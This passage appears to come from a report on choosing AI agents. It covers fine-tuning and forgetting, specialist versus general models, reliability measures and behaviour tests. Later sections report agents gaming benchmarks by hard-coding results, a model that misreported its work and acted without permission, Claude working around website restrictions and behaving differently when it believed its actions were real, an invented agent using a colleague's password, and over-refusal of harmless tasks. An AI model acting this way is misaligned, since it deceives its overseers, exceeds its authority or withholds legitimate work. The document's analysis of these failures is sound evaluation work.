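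The experiment also gave every mixed run the full set of mathematics examples plus the language examples. At a 1-to-1 ratio, this doubled the training from about 4,600 steps to 9,200. The result is evidence against the necessity claim, but it doesn't test the budget claim, because the two domains never had to share a fixed amount of training.

### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

One explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original model (π₀) and the trained model (π) give to each possible answer *y*:

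drift = Σ π₀(*y*) ln(π₀(*y*)/π(*y*))

They studied it in a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained the network to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image, and checked how much it forgot about clothing. An invented example shows why the method matters. Before training, the network sees an even digit and answers "4" half of the time:

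| Answer | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation of "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 50% | 82.5% | 1% |
| "2" | 10% | 16.5% | 98% |
| An odd digit | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Drift | | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both reach 99% accuracy. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers that the network already gives, roughly in proportion to how often it gives them, while imitation pushes the network towards whichever correct answer the teacher chose.

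In the digit experiment, drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. In language models it accounted for 71%. When the team chose the labels for imitation to minimize drift, models trained by imitation forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the damage comes from the data the model imitates rather than from imitation itself.

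Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation, usually even without a penalty for drifting from the original model. The advantage came from training the model on its own current answers. Imitation also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers to train on at the start of each pass through the data.

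*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that drift doesn't fully predict forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's circuits, the groups of internal components that work together on a task, but learned the new task more slowly. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting mainly to words in the training text that contradict the model's confident predictions. Models with 4 to 32 billion parameters forgot much less when trained with a version of imitation that allows for such conflicts.

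Reinforcement learning can also make a model lose abilities. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training in mathematics, using 16 solutions per question from each model. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. They suggest that reinforcement learning favours whichever strategies work on the training problems, so performance may fall on tasks that need different ones. Imitation is narrower still, because it favours only the strategies in the demonstrations. Later training can also undo part of an earlier gain. In *CARE-RL*, a model gained 9.9 points in following instructions, then lost 1.9 of them during reinforcement learning in chat and mathematics.

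The most serious challenge to the method claim is *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026), which argues that earlier studies made imitation look worse than it is by training too aggressively. When Joshi and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples reduced its score on the new task by 1 point but preserved more than 9 points on older skills. They also repeated one of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues and found settings at which imitation matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, in a different comparison, but found that it couldn't reach the same performance.

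This weakens the claim that imitation is inherently destructive, and raises the possibility that gentler settings would have prevented much of the damage in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. But Shenfeld and colleagues had trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, and reinforcement learning still did better. Joshi and colleagues mostly compared imitation with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers under the guidance of a copy that can see the worked solution. The two did about equally well on science and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, however, even after careful tuning, imitation could gain only 7.3 points without losing more than 3 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 18.5.

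Developers can make the damage worse by judging a training run by one score. In the science experiment, settings chosen only for their result on the new task scored 2.2 points higher on that task, but 7.1 points lower on older skills, than settings chosen for both. Checking older skills needn't take many tests. Joshi and colleagues tested nine skills, but testing only three of them (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings in all three of their 7-billion-parameter experiments. B's developer could similarly retest coding and writing after each round of training on scans.

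## Whether specialist systems outperform generalists

B's developer could also leave B as it is and build a separate system that only reads scans. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend this approach for AI in general. For example, they say the system that predicts how proteins fold shouldn't also fold laundry.

### The argument for specialising

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are not a good model of generality. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is good only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. They think the same holds for most tasks that evolution didn't prepare people for.

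Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides partly mean different things by "general". The dispute matters little to a firm choosing an agent, because nearly all the work it wants done is work people already do.

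Goldfeder and colleagues' more important argument is that resources are limited. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Tasks that compete for the same parameters can also interfere with one another, as happened in some of the training experiments. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well partly because its developers fitted its design and training data to that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a general system might match such a specialist if it specialised internally, for example by sending different inputs to different parts of its network.

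The strength of this argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten domains requires 50 units of training in skills they all share, such as reading and reasoning, and 5 units of its own. One specialist needs 55 units and ten separate specialists need 550, but a generalist for all ten domains needs only 100. A developer with 55 units can train only a specialist, but 100 units are enough for a generalist that matches all ten specialists. If the domains shared nothing, a generalist would need as much training as the ten specialists together.

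Goldfeder and colleagues would also judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, because nobody can test an unlimited list of skills one at a time. This objection applies to capability profiles as well as to single scores. But a firm that needs an agent now has to know what it can already do.

### What the no free lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns searching for good options. Let *X* be a finite set of options, *Y* a finite set of possible scores, and *f* a function that gives each option its score. An algorithm tries *m* different options one at a time, and may use the scores it has seen to choose the next option. Let *d* be the sequence of scores it sees. For any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

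Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where each sum runs over every possible function from *X* to *Y*. If all these functions count equally, any measure of success based on the scores seen has the same average for every algorithm. Wolpert proved a similar result for learning from examples.

If each of three boxes in a row may or may not contain a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the left box and then the middle one. Another opens the left box, then the middle one if the left held a prize and the right one if it didn't. Each finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. Any other strategy for opening two boxes would do equally well, because the contents of the opened boxes give no information about the rest.

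A single regularity can make one strategy better than another. Suppose the left and middle boxes always match, which leaves four possible arrangements. Opening the left and right boxes finds a prize in three of the four, while opening the left and middle boxes finds one in only two.

The theorem's average therefore has little bearing on ordinary work, which is full of regularities. Two pictures of a handwritten 7 that differ by one pixel almost always show the same digit, but a typical function from the theorem's full set would give them unrelated labels. Nearly all of those functions have no pattern. Among functions with yes-or-no outputs, fewer than one in 1,000 has a description at least 11 bits shorter than a complete list of its outputs.

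The theorem supports the claim that no system can be best at everything computable, but it doesn't imply that a generalist must be worse than a specialist at reading scans. A program can match two specialists by identifying which of their jobs it has received and running that specialist's method. Such a program may be large and need a lot of resources, but the theorem doesn't account for resource limits.

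### When an ideal generalist loses nothing

A 2026 theorem starts from a particular mix of tasks, which it calls a task ecology. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, asks which facts about the world a language model has to keep apart to predict text as well as possible. The model sorts possible states of the world into groups and treats all the states in a group alike. Its lowest achievable loss is

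*L** = H(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + E[Σ *π*ₓ JSₓ(*C*)]

*W* is the state of the world, *C* the text so far and *Y* the next token. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even given the exact state. In the second term, *π*ₓ is the probability of group *x*, and JSₓ (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the correct predictions differ between states in that group. E is the average over the texts in the mix. The second term is zero only if the model never groups together states whose correct predictions differ on the tasks.

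For example, suppose a handwritten mark is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two. When a task requires identifying the digit, the model's best prediction gives each a probability of one half, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its loss. The confusion doesn't affect its loss on coding tasks that don't involve the mark.

The theorem doesn't mention specialists, but a result about them follows from it. The second term is an average of quantities that are never negative. If it is zero for the whole mix, it must also be zero for each domain in the mix, and no specialist can have a lower loss than that. An ideal generalist therefore matches every specialist, under these conditions:

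- The number of relevant world states is finite.
- The model's weights stay fixed, with no separate fine-tuning for each task.
- The model has enough capacity to keep apart every pair of states that any domain distinguishes.
- Training actually finds the best solution, and the model makes perfect use of what it has kept apart.
- The work in use draws on the same mix of tasks as the training.

Real models don't meet all of these conditions. The theorem describes the best possible result but doesn't show that ordinary training reaches it. The last condition fails whenever a firm's work requires a distinction that was missing from the training data.

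Dalla Riva also models training that favours simpler models, with *β* as the strength of that preference. Suppose the 1 and the 7 are the only two states, and 1% of the training texts involve identifying the digit. The model should then distinguish the two only if *β* is below 0.01, whereas a specialist trained entirely on such texts would distinguish them for any *β* below 1. A generalist may therefore develop a blind spot by dropping a distinction that rarely matters in training, even though some user depends on it every day. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that real training follows this formula.

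A small experiment suggests that a generalist may need only a modest amount of material from a domain. Dalla Riva trained tiny models on code in Lisp, a bracket-heavy programming language, and tested whether they predicted code with balanced brackets better than code with shuffled ones. Models trained on code without brackets predicted balanced code no better. When a tenth of the training code had brackets, balanced code had an advantage of 0.46, compared with 0.78 when all of it did.

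The two theorems are compatible because one averages over every possible problem, while the other assumes a fixed mix of tasks and ample resources. Neither can show which system is better for a given job and budget.

### Comparing real models

The largest of three recent comparisons favours general models. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science, with images such as spectra, gels and microscope pictures. The test dates from August 2026, and the team has since added newer models. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for the four science-specialised models. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialist scored 29.0%.

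This is a good reason to prefer a leading general model for such questions, but weak evidence that specialising in science lowers performance. All four specialists belong to the Intern family. One of them, Intern-S1-Pro, came out about half a year before the two highest-scoring general models, which may also be much larger. Han and colleagues tested three general models at both the default and maximum reasoning settings, but reported only the results at maximum. They acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of specialisation from those of size, training and settings. Most of the team works at Alibaba, which makes some of the general models, but this probably explains little of the gap, since models from Google and OpenAI scored highest.

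Scores on the test also depend on general skills. The most common error, accounting for about a third of mistakes in the median model, was reading images imprecisely, so a model trained on scientific text could know more chemistry than its rivals and still misread a graph. Nearly half of the questions span more than one of the three sciences, and the 28 models averaged 32.0% on those, compared with 38.6% on the rest.

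In *Intern-S1-Pro*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a second comparison, between their trillion-parameter model of that name, which covers both general and scientific tasks, and a specialist in biological sequences. Both had trained on the same core biological data. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 to the specialist's 39.2 and did better on 17 of 21 tasks.

Without two protein tasks, that lead shrinks from 13.2 points to 7.8. On one of them, the specialist scored 2.6 and Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.1. Intern-S1-Pro is also the larger model, and its developers had rewritten the biological data in more fluent language. The comparison therefore shows that a large general model can learn a specialist's material and do better overall, but not how much of the gain came from breadth.

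Another result in the same paper favours the specialist. The best of the other general models on the biology tasks, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 12.0, less than a third of the specialist's score. These models presumably hadn't trained on this material, and unfamiliar answer formats may explain part of the gap. Still, a firm with data that general developers lack has a good reason to train its own model on that data, though it could start from a general one.

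Intern-S1-Pro is the generalist in this comparison but one of the four specialists in the test by Han and colleagues. The labels are relative, so knowing what a model was trained on is more useful than knowing whether it counts as a specialist.

The third comparison favours a specialist. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, started with Qwen3-14B, a general model with 14 billion parameters. They used AI models to extract facts from a neuroscience textbook, such as that the substantia nigra produces dopamine, and to check them. This gave them a network of 19,755 facts. They then generated multiple-choice questions that require linking several facts. The model learned from questions with one or two links, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and they tested it on questions with three to five:

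| Model | Three links | Four links | Five links | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 81.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| After imitation | 88.7% | 88.3% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9% | 85.2% | 82.2% | 84.8% |

The specialist beat Gemini, a far larger model, by an average of 4.8 points. With 1,000 questions of each length, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the design of the test may explain it. The test questions come from the same network of facts as the training questions and have the same format. Unlike Gemini, the specialist had practised many of the individual links in that network. If the network contains errors, the specialist may also have learned wrong answers that the test counts as correct. Stephen and Jha, who were testing their own method, expect a leading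 model trained in the same way to do even better.

The gain of 11.4 points over the original Qwen model is more informative, because both versions have the same size and design. It shows that specialised training can greatly improve a small model in its own field, at least on questions of this kind. The test doesn't cover open-ended questions, discoveries too recent for the textbook, or how the training affected the model's other skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro has successors, so its result is a poor guide to what general models can do now.

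None of the three comparisons holds everything else constant. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same amount of material from the specialty, with other work added for only one of them. Both would then answer questions from a source that neither had seen.

### One agent with many tools

A general agent can also differ from a specialised one in its scaffold. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, studied this with General AgentBench, which combines 496 tasks from seven benchmarks of searching, coding, reasoning and tool use. They ran ten models in a specialised setting, where an agent had only the tools for the task's domain, and in a general setting, where it had the tools for every domain and had to work out which ones the task required. The combined tool descriptions took up almost 64,000 tokens before the agent started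 work.

The reported average scores fell by between 7% and 31% in the general setting, with most of the losses around 10 to 30%. These are relative losses. GPT-5, for example, fell from 60.9 to 47.1, which is 13.8 points or 23%. (Some of the reported averages differ from the plain mean of the seven benchmark scores. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 1%, not 7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 20%, not 27%.)

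The changes varied widely between models and benchmarks:

| Model | Web research (BrowseComp) | Mathematics in long texts (MathHay) | Customer service (Tau2-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.2 → 23.1 | 32.0 → 36.0 | 49.0 → 48.0 |
| GPT-5 | 45.0 → 27.4 | 64.0 → 64.0 | 60.0 → 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.0 → 8.9 | 61.3 → 24.0 | 50.0 → 46.0 |

These losses come from how the agent handles a larger set of tools and a longer prompt. Training in many domains can't have caused them, because each model had the same weights in both settings.

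Choosing the wrong tool is one possible cause, but it can't easily explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than half of its score on MathHay, which needs no tools. The extra descriptions may have distracted the model, or it may have tried tools that didn't help. General difficulty with long texts seems less likely, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the ten models on three ordinary tests of long texts. GPT-5 lost nothing on MathHay but almost half of its score in customer service, where it had to pick the right tools.

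Extra tools sometimes helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on both search benchmarks, and Li and colleagues found that such gains came from tools borrowed from other domains. In one task, an agent limited to web search needed six rounds to find an AI model and learned little about it. An agent with the full set of tools queried a catalogue of AI models directly and got a detailed description.

General AgentBench therefore measures the performance lost when a general agent is shown every tool at once, which is only one way to build such an agent. A scaffold that first picked out a few relevant tools might avoid much of the loss. Two more experiments would help separate the causes: telling the agent which domain the task belongs to, and replacing the unneeded tool descriptions with irrelevant text of the same length. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the customer-service results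 come from only 50 tasks, so the individual figures are unlikely to hold for current agents.

### Handing work to a specialist

A firm can use both a generalist and specialists by having a general agent take every request and call a specialised tool or model when necessary. Goldfeder and colleagues favour such combinations for important work, provided somebody deliberately designs how the parts coordinate.

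The combined system can do much worse than its best part. Suppose B gets a scan-reading model that is right 95% of the time. B sends it 80% of the scans and tries to read the rest itself, with its usual success rate of 5%. When the answer comes back correct, B spoils it one time in ten, perhaps by putting the figure in the wrong column. The system then handles

0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 69%

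of the scans correctly. If the job requires 90%, a buyer who sees the reader's score of 95 and expects the same from the whole system has a blind spot, although the reader itself works well.

The nearest evidence comes from the science test, where Han and colleagues gave eleven models web search and ten of them a code interpreter as well. All eleven scored higher with tools, but the best score rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. Tools corrected 708 answers and spoiled 250. Almost half of the spoiled answers came from combining the tool's results badly with the original evidence, a quarter from choosing the wrong action, and about a sixth from misreading what the tool returned. A more accurate tool wouldn't necessarily have prevented any of these errors.

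Information can also be lost when a general agent passes a request to a specialist. Han and colleagues removed the images from their questions and found that models reported the missing image and declined to answer in only 9.2% of cases. The instructions asked for an answer, and some questions contained enough clues for a guess. But a specialist that receives a request without its attachment may well return a confident reply, and the general agent may have no way to tell that the attachment was missing.

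Asking several specialists and keeping the best answer brings a different problem, which is identifying the best answer. On General AgentBench, giving models four attempts at each task instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by roughly half. But the models often failed to pick the correct attempt, and using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally worked no better. An agent that can't do a task may also be unable to recognise a good answer to it.

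### When to choose a specialist

A specialist is most likely to be the better choice when the work is narrow and steady, the firm has good data that general models lack, and it is easy to tell which jobs belong to the specialist. A specialist with 14 billion parameters is also much cheaper to run than a leading general model, so it may be worth using for millions of similar requests even if it is slightly less accurate.

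A general agent is the safer choice when requests are unpredictable or combine several fields. General models also improve quickly, so a firm should regularly compare its specialist system with a current general model, giving both the same reference material and tools. Otherwise, the firm may pay for a separate system when a general model with a textbook in its prompt would have done as well.

The specialist's boundary needs its own tests, because a high score within the specialty says nothing about what happens just outside it. For the scan reader, they could include:

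| Where it can fail | What to test |
|---|---|
| B keeps a scan, or sends the reader something else | Mix scans with similar files that B should handle itself, and count both kinds of error |
| A page is missing or blurred when the reader gets it | Remove or damage pages and see whether the system reports a problem |
| The document is outside the reader's range | Try new layouts, other languages and handwriting, and check whether the reader declines |
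| B changes or misuses a correct reading | Compare the reader's output with the finished work |

The firm should run these tests on the complete system and repeat them whenever it replaces either part. A new version of B might send different scans to the reader even if the reader hasn't changed.

Specialist systems need testing within their specialty as well as at its boundary. The Go programs misjudged rings of stones in the only game they played. Stephen and Jha likewise found that their neuroscience model confused closely related things, such as two types of receptor for the same chemical. Someone who relied on that model would need to test it with extra questions about such pairs.

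## What capability measures leave out

Suppose two versions of agent A both score 80 in every domain. A firm asks each to download an invoice from a supplier's website, but the site blocks automated visitors. One version stops and reports the problem. The other finds a colleague's password in a shared folder and logs in with it. Most firms would care which version they used, but the capability profiles don't show this difference.

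A capability profile describes what an agent can do. The firm also needs to know how consistently the agent does it, and what the agent tends to do when it can't proceed or its instructions are unclear.

A complete profile could include these as extra domains, but they need a different kind of test. A capability test gives credit for reaching a set goal. In the invoice task, the right outcome is that the agent doesn't get the invoice, so the second version would score higher on an ordinary test. Measuring consistency requires repeated runs of the same task, and most agent benchmarks report only one.

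### Running the same tasks again

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure reliability in twelve ways, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.)

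Each agent did every task five times with the same wording, and again with five rewordings. The team also made tools fail at random, changed details such as date formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

| Group of measures | What they cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, actions and costs stay the same when the agent repeats a task | Results varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
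| Robustness | Accuracy after rewording, tool failures or format changes, relative to normal accuracy | Most models coped well with failures and new formats, but some did much worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, and whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right | The match has improved; on GAIA, the ability to pick out likely failures has not |
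| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

The measure for consistent results is

*C* = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeed. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Agent D, which succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails the same tenth, gets 1. Agent C, which has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, would get about 0.71.

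An agent that fails every task also gets a *C* of 1, so *C* means little without the success rate. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they reliably failed them. Five runs is also a small sample. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would average a *C* of 0.2 over five runs, although the formula gives 0 for its true success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues combine the first three groups into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

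The paper keeps safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Its safety score has a milder form of the same problem, since it is 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity. An agent that commits a severe violation (weight 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation (weight 0.25) in 4% of tasks. The paper avoids this problem by also reporting frequency and severity separately.

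The findings on predictability matter to anyone who wants to use an agent's confidence to decide which work to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no more useful for finding the failures than an average score of 80%.

Measuring reliability separately adds most where agents still fail fairly often. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can have a *C* as low as 0.36, while one that succeeds 99% of the time must have a *C* of at least 0.96. Some people argue that a separate measure is unnecessary because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but point out that no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks.

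The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and relied on a language model to judge rule-breaking. The newest models it covers, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Its conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy may therefore not hold for other kinds of work or for the latest agents.

Requiring success on every repeated attempt can also change which model ranks first. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 led τ-bench's leaderboard in May 2026 on single attempts, with 70%. When all four attempts had to succeed, Qwen3.5 led with 56%, down only 12 points from its single-attempt score of about 68%. Its rivals typically lost about 18 points.

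If Qwen3.5 had the same 68% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all four attempts on only about 21% of them (0.68⁴). It therefore resembles agent D more than agent C, and a firm could probably learn which tasks not to give it. Settings also affect consistency. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.2 raised its retail customer service score by 14 points for single attempts and by 23 points when all four attempts had to succeed.

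### Six decisions an agent has to make

*AgentAtlas*, from May 2026, is mainly a scheme for describing behaviour. It lists six decisions that an agent may face at any point in a task:

| Decision | When it is right | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The task is clear, authorised and safe | Acting too readily |
| Ask | Going ahead without more information would probably lead to a wrong or unsafe action | Asking unnecessary questions |
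| Refuse | The action is harmful or beyond the agent's authority | Refusing harmless requests |
| Stop | The task is finished or impossible, or further action would be pointless or unsafe | Going round in circles |
| Confirm | The action is allowed, but sensitive or hard to undo | Overlooking that it can't be undone |
| Recover | Something has gone wrong and needs repair or a new plan | Carrying on regardless |

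The version of A that took the password acted when it should have stopped. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and ask about every detail, until the user might as well do the work. Behaviour tests therefore need some tasks where the agent should go ahead and others where it should stop. Otherwise, an agent could do well by always making the same choice.

Good decisions can also raise success rates. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite an experiment on coding tasks with missing details, in which a system completed 69.4% of the tasks when it asked questions only if it was unsure, compared with 61.2% without this approach.

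For mistakes made along the way, they adapt nine categories from AgentRx, a Microsoft project that diagnoses failed runs:

1. Misunderstanding the goal
2. Choosing the wrong tool
3. Using the right tool on the wrong target
4. Misreading a screen or a tool's output
5. Breaking a rule or a user's constraint
6. Failing to recover from an earlier mistake
7. Repeating actions or continuing too long
8. Trusting malicious content, such as hidden instructions on a web page
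9. Relying on outdated or corrupted memory

They then label the kind of mistake separately from its consequence. An agent that emails a file to the wrong address makes the same mistake whether the recipient is a colleague or a stranger, but sending it to a stranger may leak private data.

To see which of these things evaluators already measure, Mazaheri and Mazaheri rated fifteen agent benchmarks on six aspects of behaviour. A benchmark could measure an aspect directly, involve it without scoring it separately, or leave it out:

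| Aspect | Measured directly | Involved but not scored separately | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Security against attacks | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistakes along the way | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| The six decisions | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Memory | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 6 | 9 |

These ratings are the judgement of two people, and the paper's text names three benchmarks that its ratings leave out. One of them, OSWorld-Human, measures efficiency, so the zero in the last row is probably too low. In its tests of agents that operate a computer, the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, and the best agent's score fell from 42.5% to 17.4% under a stricter rule that accounted for extra steps. Even with some errors in the ratings, it seems clear that benchmarks test tool use far more often than they test whether an agent knows when to stop or ask.

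Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested their scheme on eight models. Given 684 short descriptions of situations and a list of the six decisions, seven of the models picked the right decision 87% to 95% of the time. This is weak evidence about how agents behave, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the situations and the answers, and no human checked a sample of them. More importantly, an agent that picks "confirm" from a list may still fail to confirm two hours into a task.

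Having a list to choose from probably helped the models. In a related test, where models diagnosed what had gone wrong in a failed run, removing the list of categories lowered every model's accuracy by 14 to 40 points. Performance also varied between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best at choosing decisions, but it refused 68% of the harmless tasks in a security test.

### Failures hidden in run logs

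A success rate records only how each run ended. For their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues also examined logs of every step the agents took. They used language models to search the logs for particular kinds of behaviour, then checked a sample of the results by hand.

Agents sometimes succeeded without using the ability the benchmark was meant to test. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the benchmark's own answers online. Other agents guessed from common patterns without doing the required search. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the automatic checks.

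Web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit-card details while attempting the task, although the leak is far more serious. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would be a costly mistake with a real customer. On two of the benchmarks, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of the failed tasks.

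Following an instruction could also lower an agent's score. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld correct answers because it wasn't sure it had enough evidence. A firm that wants cautious research might prefer that agent to one with a higher score.

The logs also suggest ways to improve agents. Agents that checked their own work, for example by writing tests or comparing sources, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may not have caused all of this difference, since tasks that are easy to check may also be easier to complete.

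The hand checks tested whether the flagged behaviour was real, so they can't show how much the search missed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents may behave quite differently. Even so, these problems would have stayed hidden if the team had published only success rates.

### More capable but worse behaved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model wrote better than its predecessors and could complete more of the difficult tasks from start to finish without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had got worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

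An OpenAI model would have looked like an upgrade to a buyer who considered only its capability, but Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks. That result was weak evidence of how its successor would behave, so behaviour tests need repeating with every new version. A perfect result also can't rule out rare failures in the model tested.

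In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Working around a restriction takes skill, and a benchmark that checks only whether an agent retrieved a file would count it as a success. Developers who select models by such scores may therefore encourage behaviour they later have to prevent. A more capable agent also has more ways around a restriction, so the same tendency can do more harm.

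Anthropic's assessment of a separate set of security incidents found two recurring problems in Claude's behaviour. One was recklessness, or accepting harm to finish a task, and the other was biased reasoning, in which Claude discounted or misread signs that it was on the real internet. The second problem makes behaviour harder to test, because an agent can act differently when it believes its actions have real consequences.

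The two cases show that one can't safely infer good behaviour from a high capability score, but they are too few to establish how often capability and behaviour diverge. Both companies were also describing their own models.

### Whether safety tests add anything

Existing safety benchmarks may not measure agents' behaviour separately from their capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues argued that scores on many of these benchmarks rise with general capability. A developer could then present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, a practice they called "safetywashing". If the two kinds of score always moved together, buyers would learn nothing new from a safety score.

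If a model becomes more honest only because it has become more capable, its developer shouldn't credit special safety work, but its users still benefit. Buyers mainly need to know whether a safety test reveals differences between models that capability scores don't.

Ai2's BenchMIRT analysis found that safety and general reasoning were separate dimensions. This counts against the strongest form of the objection, that safety scores measure only capability.

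The objection still holds for some benchmarks, such as BBQ and WMDP, where scores followed reasoning more closely than safety. Other benchmarks mix the two. In WildJailbreak, scores mostly followed safety on harmful requests and reasoning on harmless ones. HarmBench's requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, were much less related to safety than its other questions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, likewise finds that a single dimension can't account for the results, but it doesn't establish what the other dimensions represent.

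It is also unclear how much of "safety" a single dimension covers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities, and three together explained 77%. The researchers named these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

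Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A model could therefore score higher on some safety benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind, which would make it less useful without improving its judgement.

The three factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks grade answers. The two benchmarks in the contextual harm factor search for particular phrases, the four in the refusal strictness factor use language models as judges, and the two in the truthfulness factor use other automatic scoring programs. Grading all eight the same way would show whether the same factors still appear.

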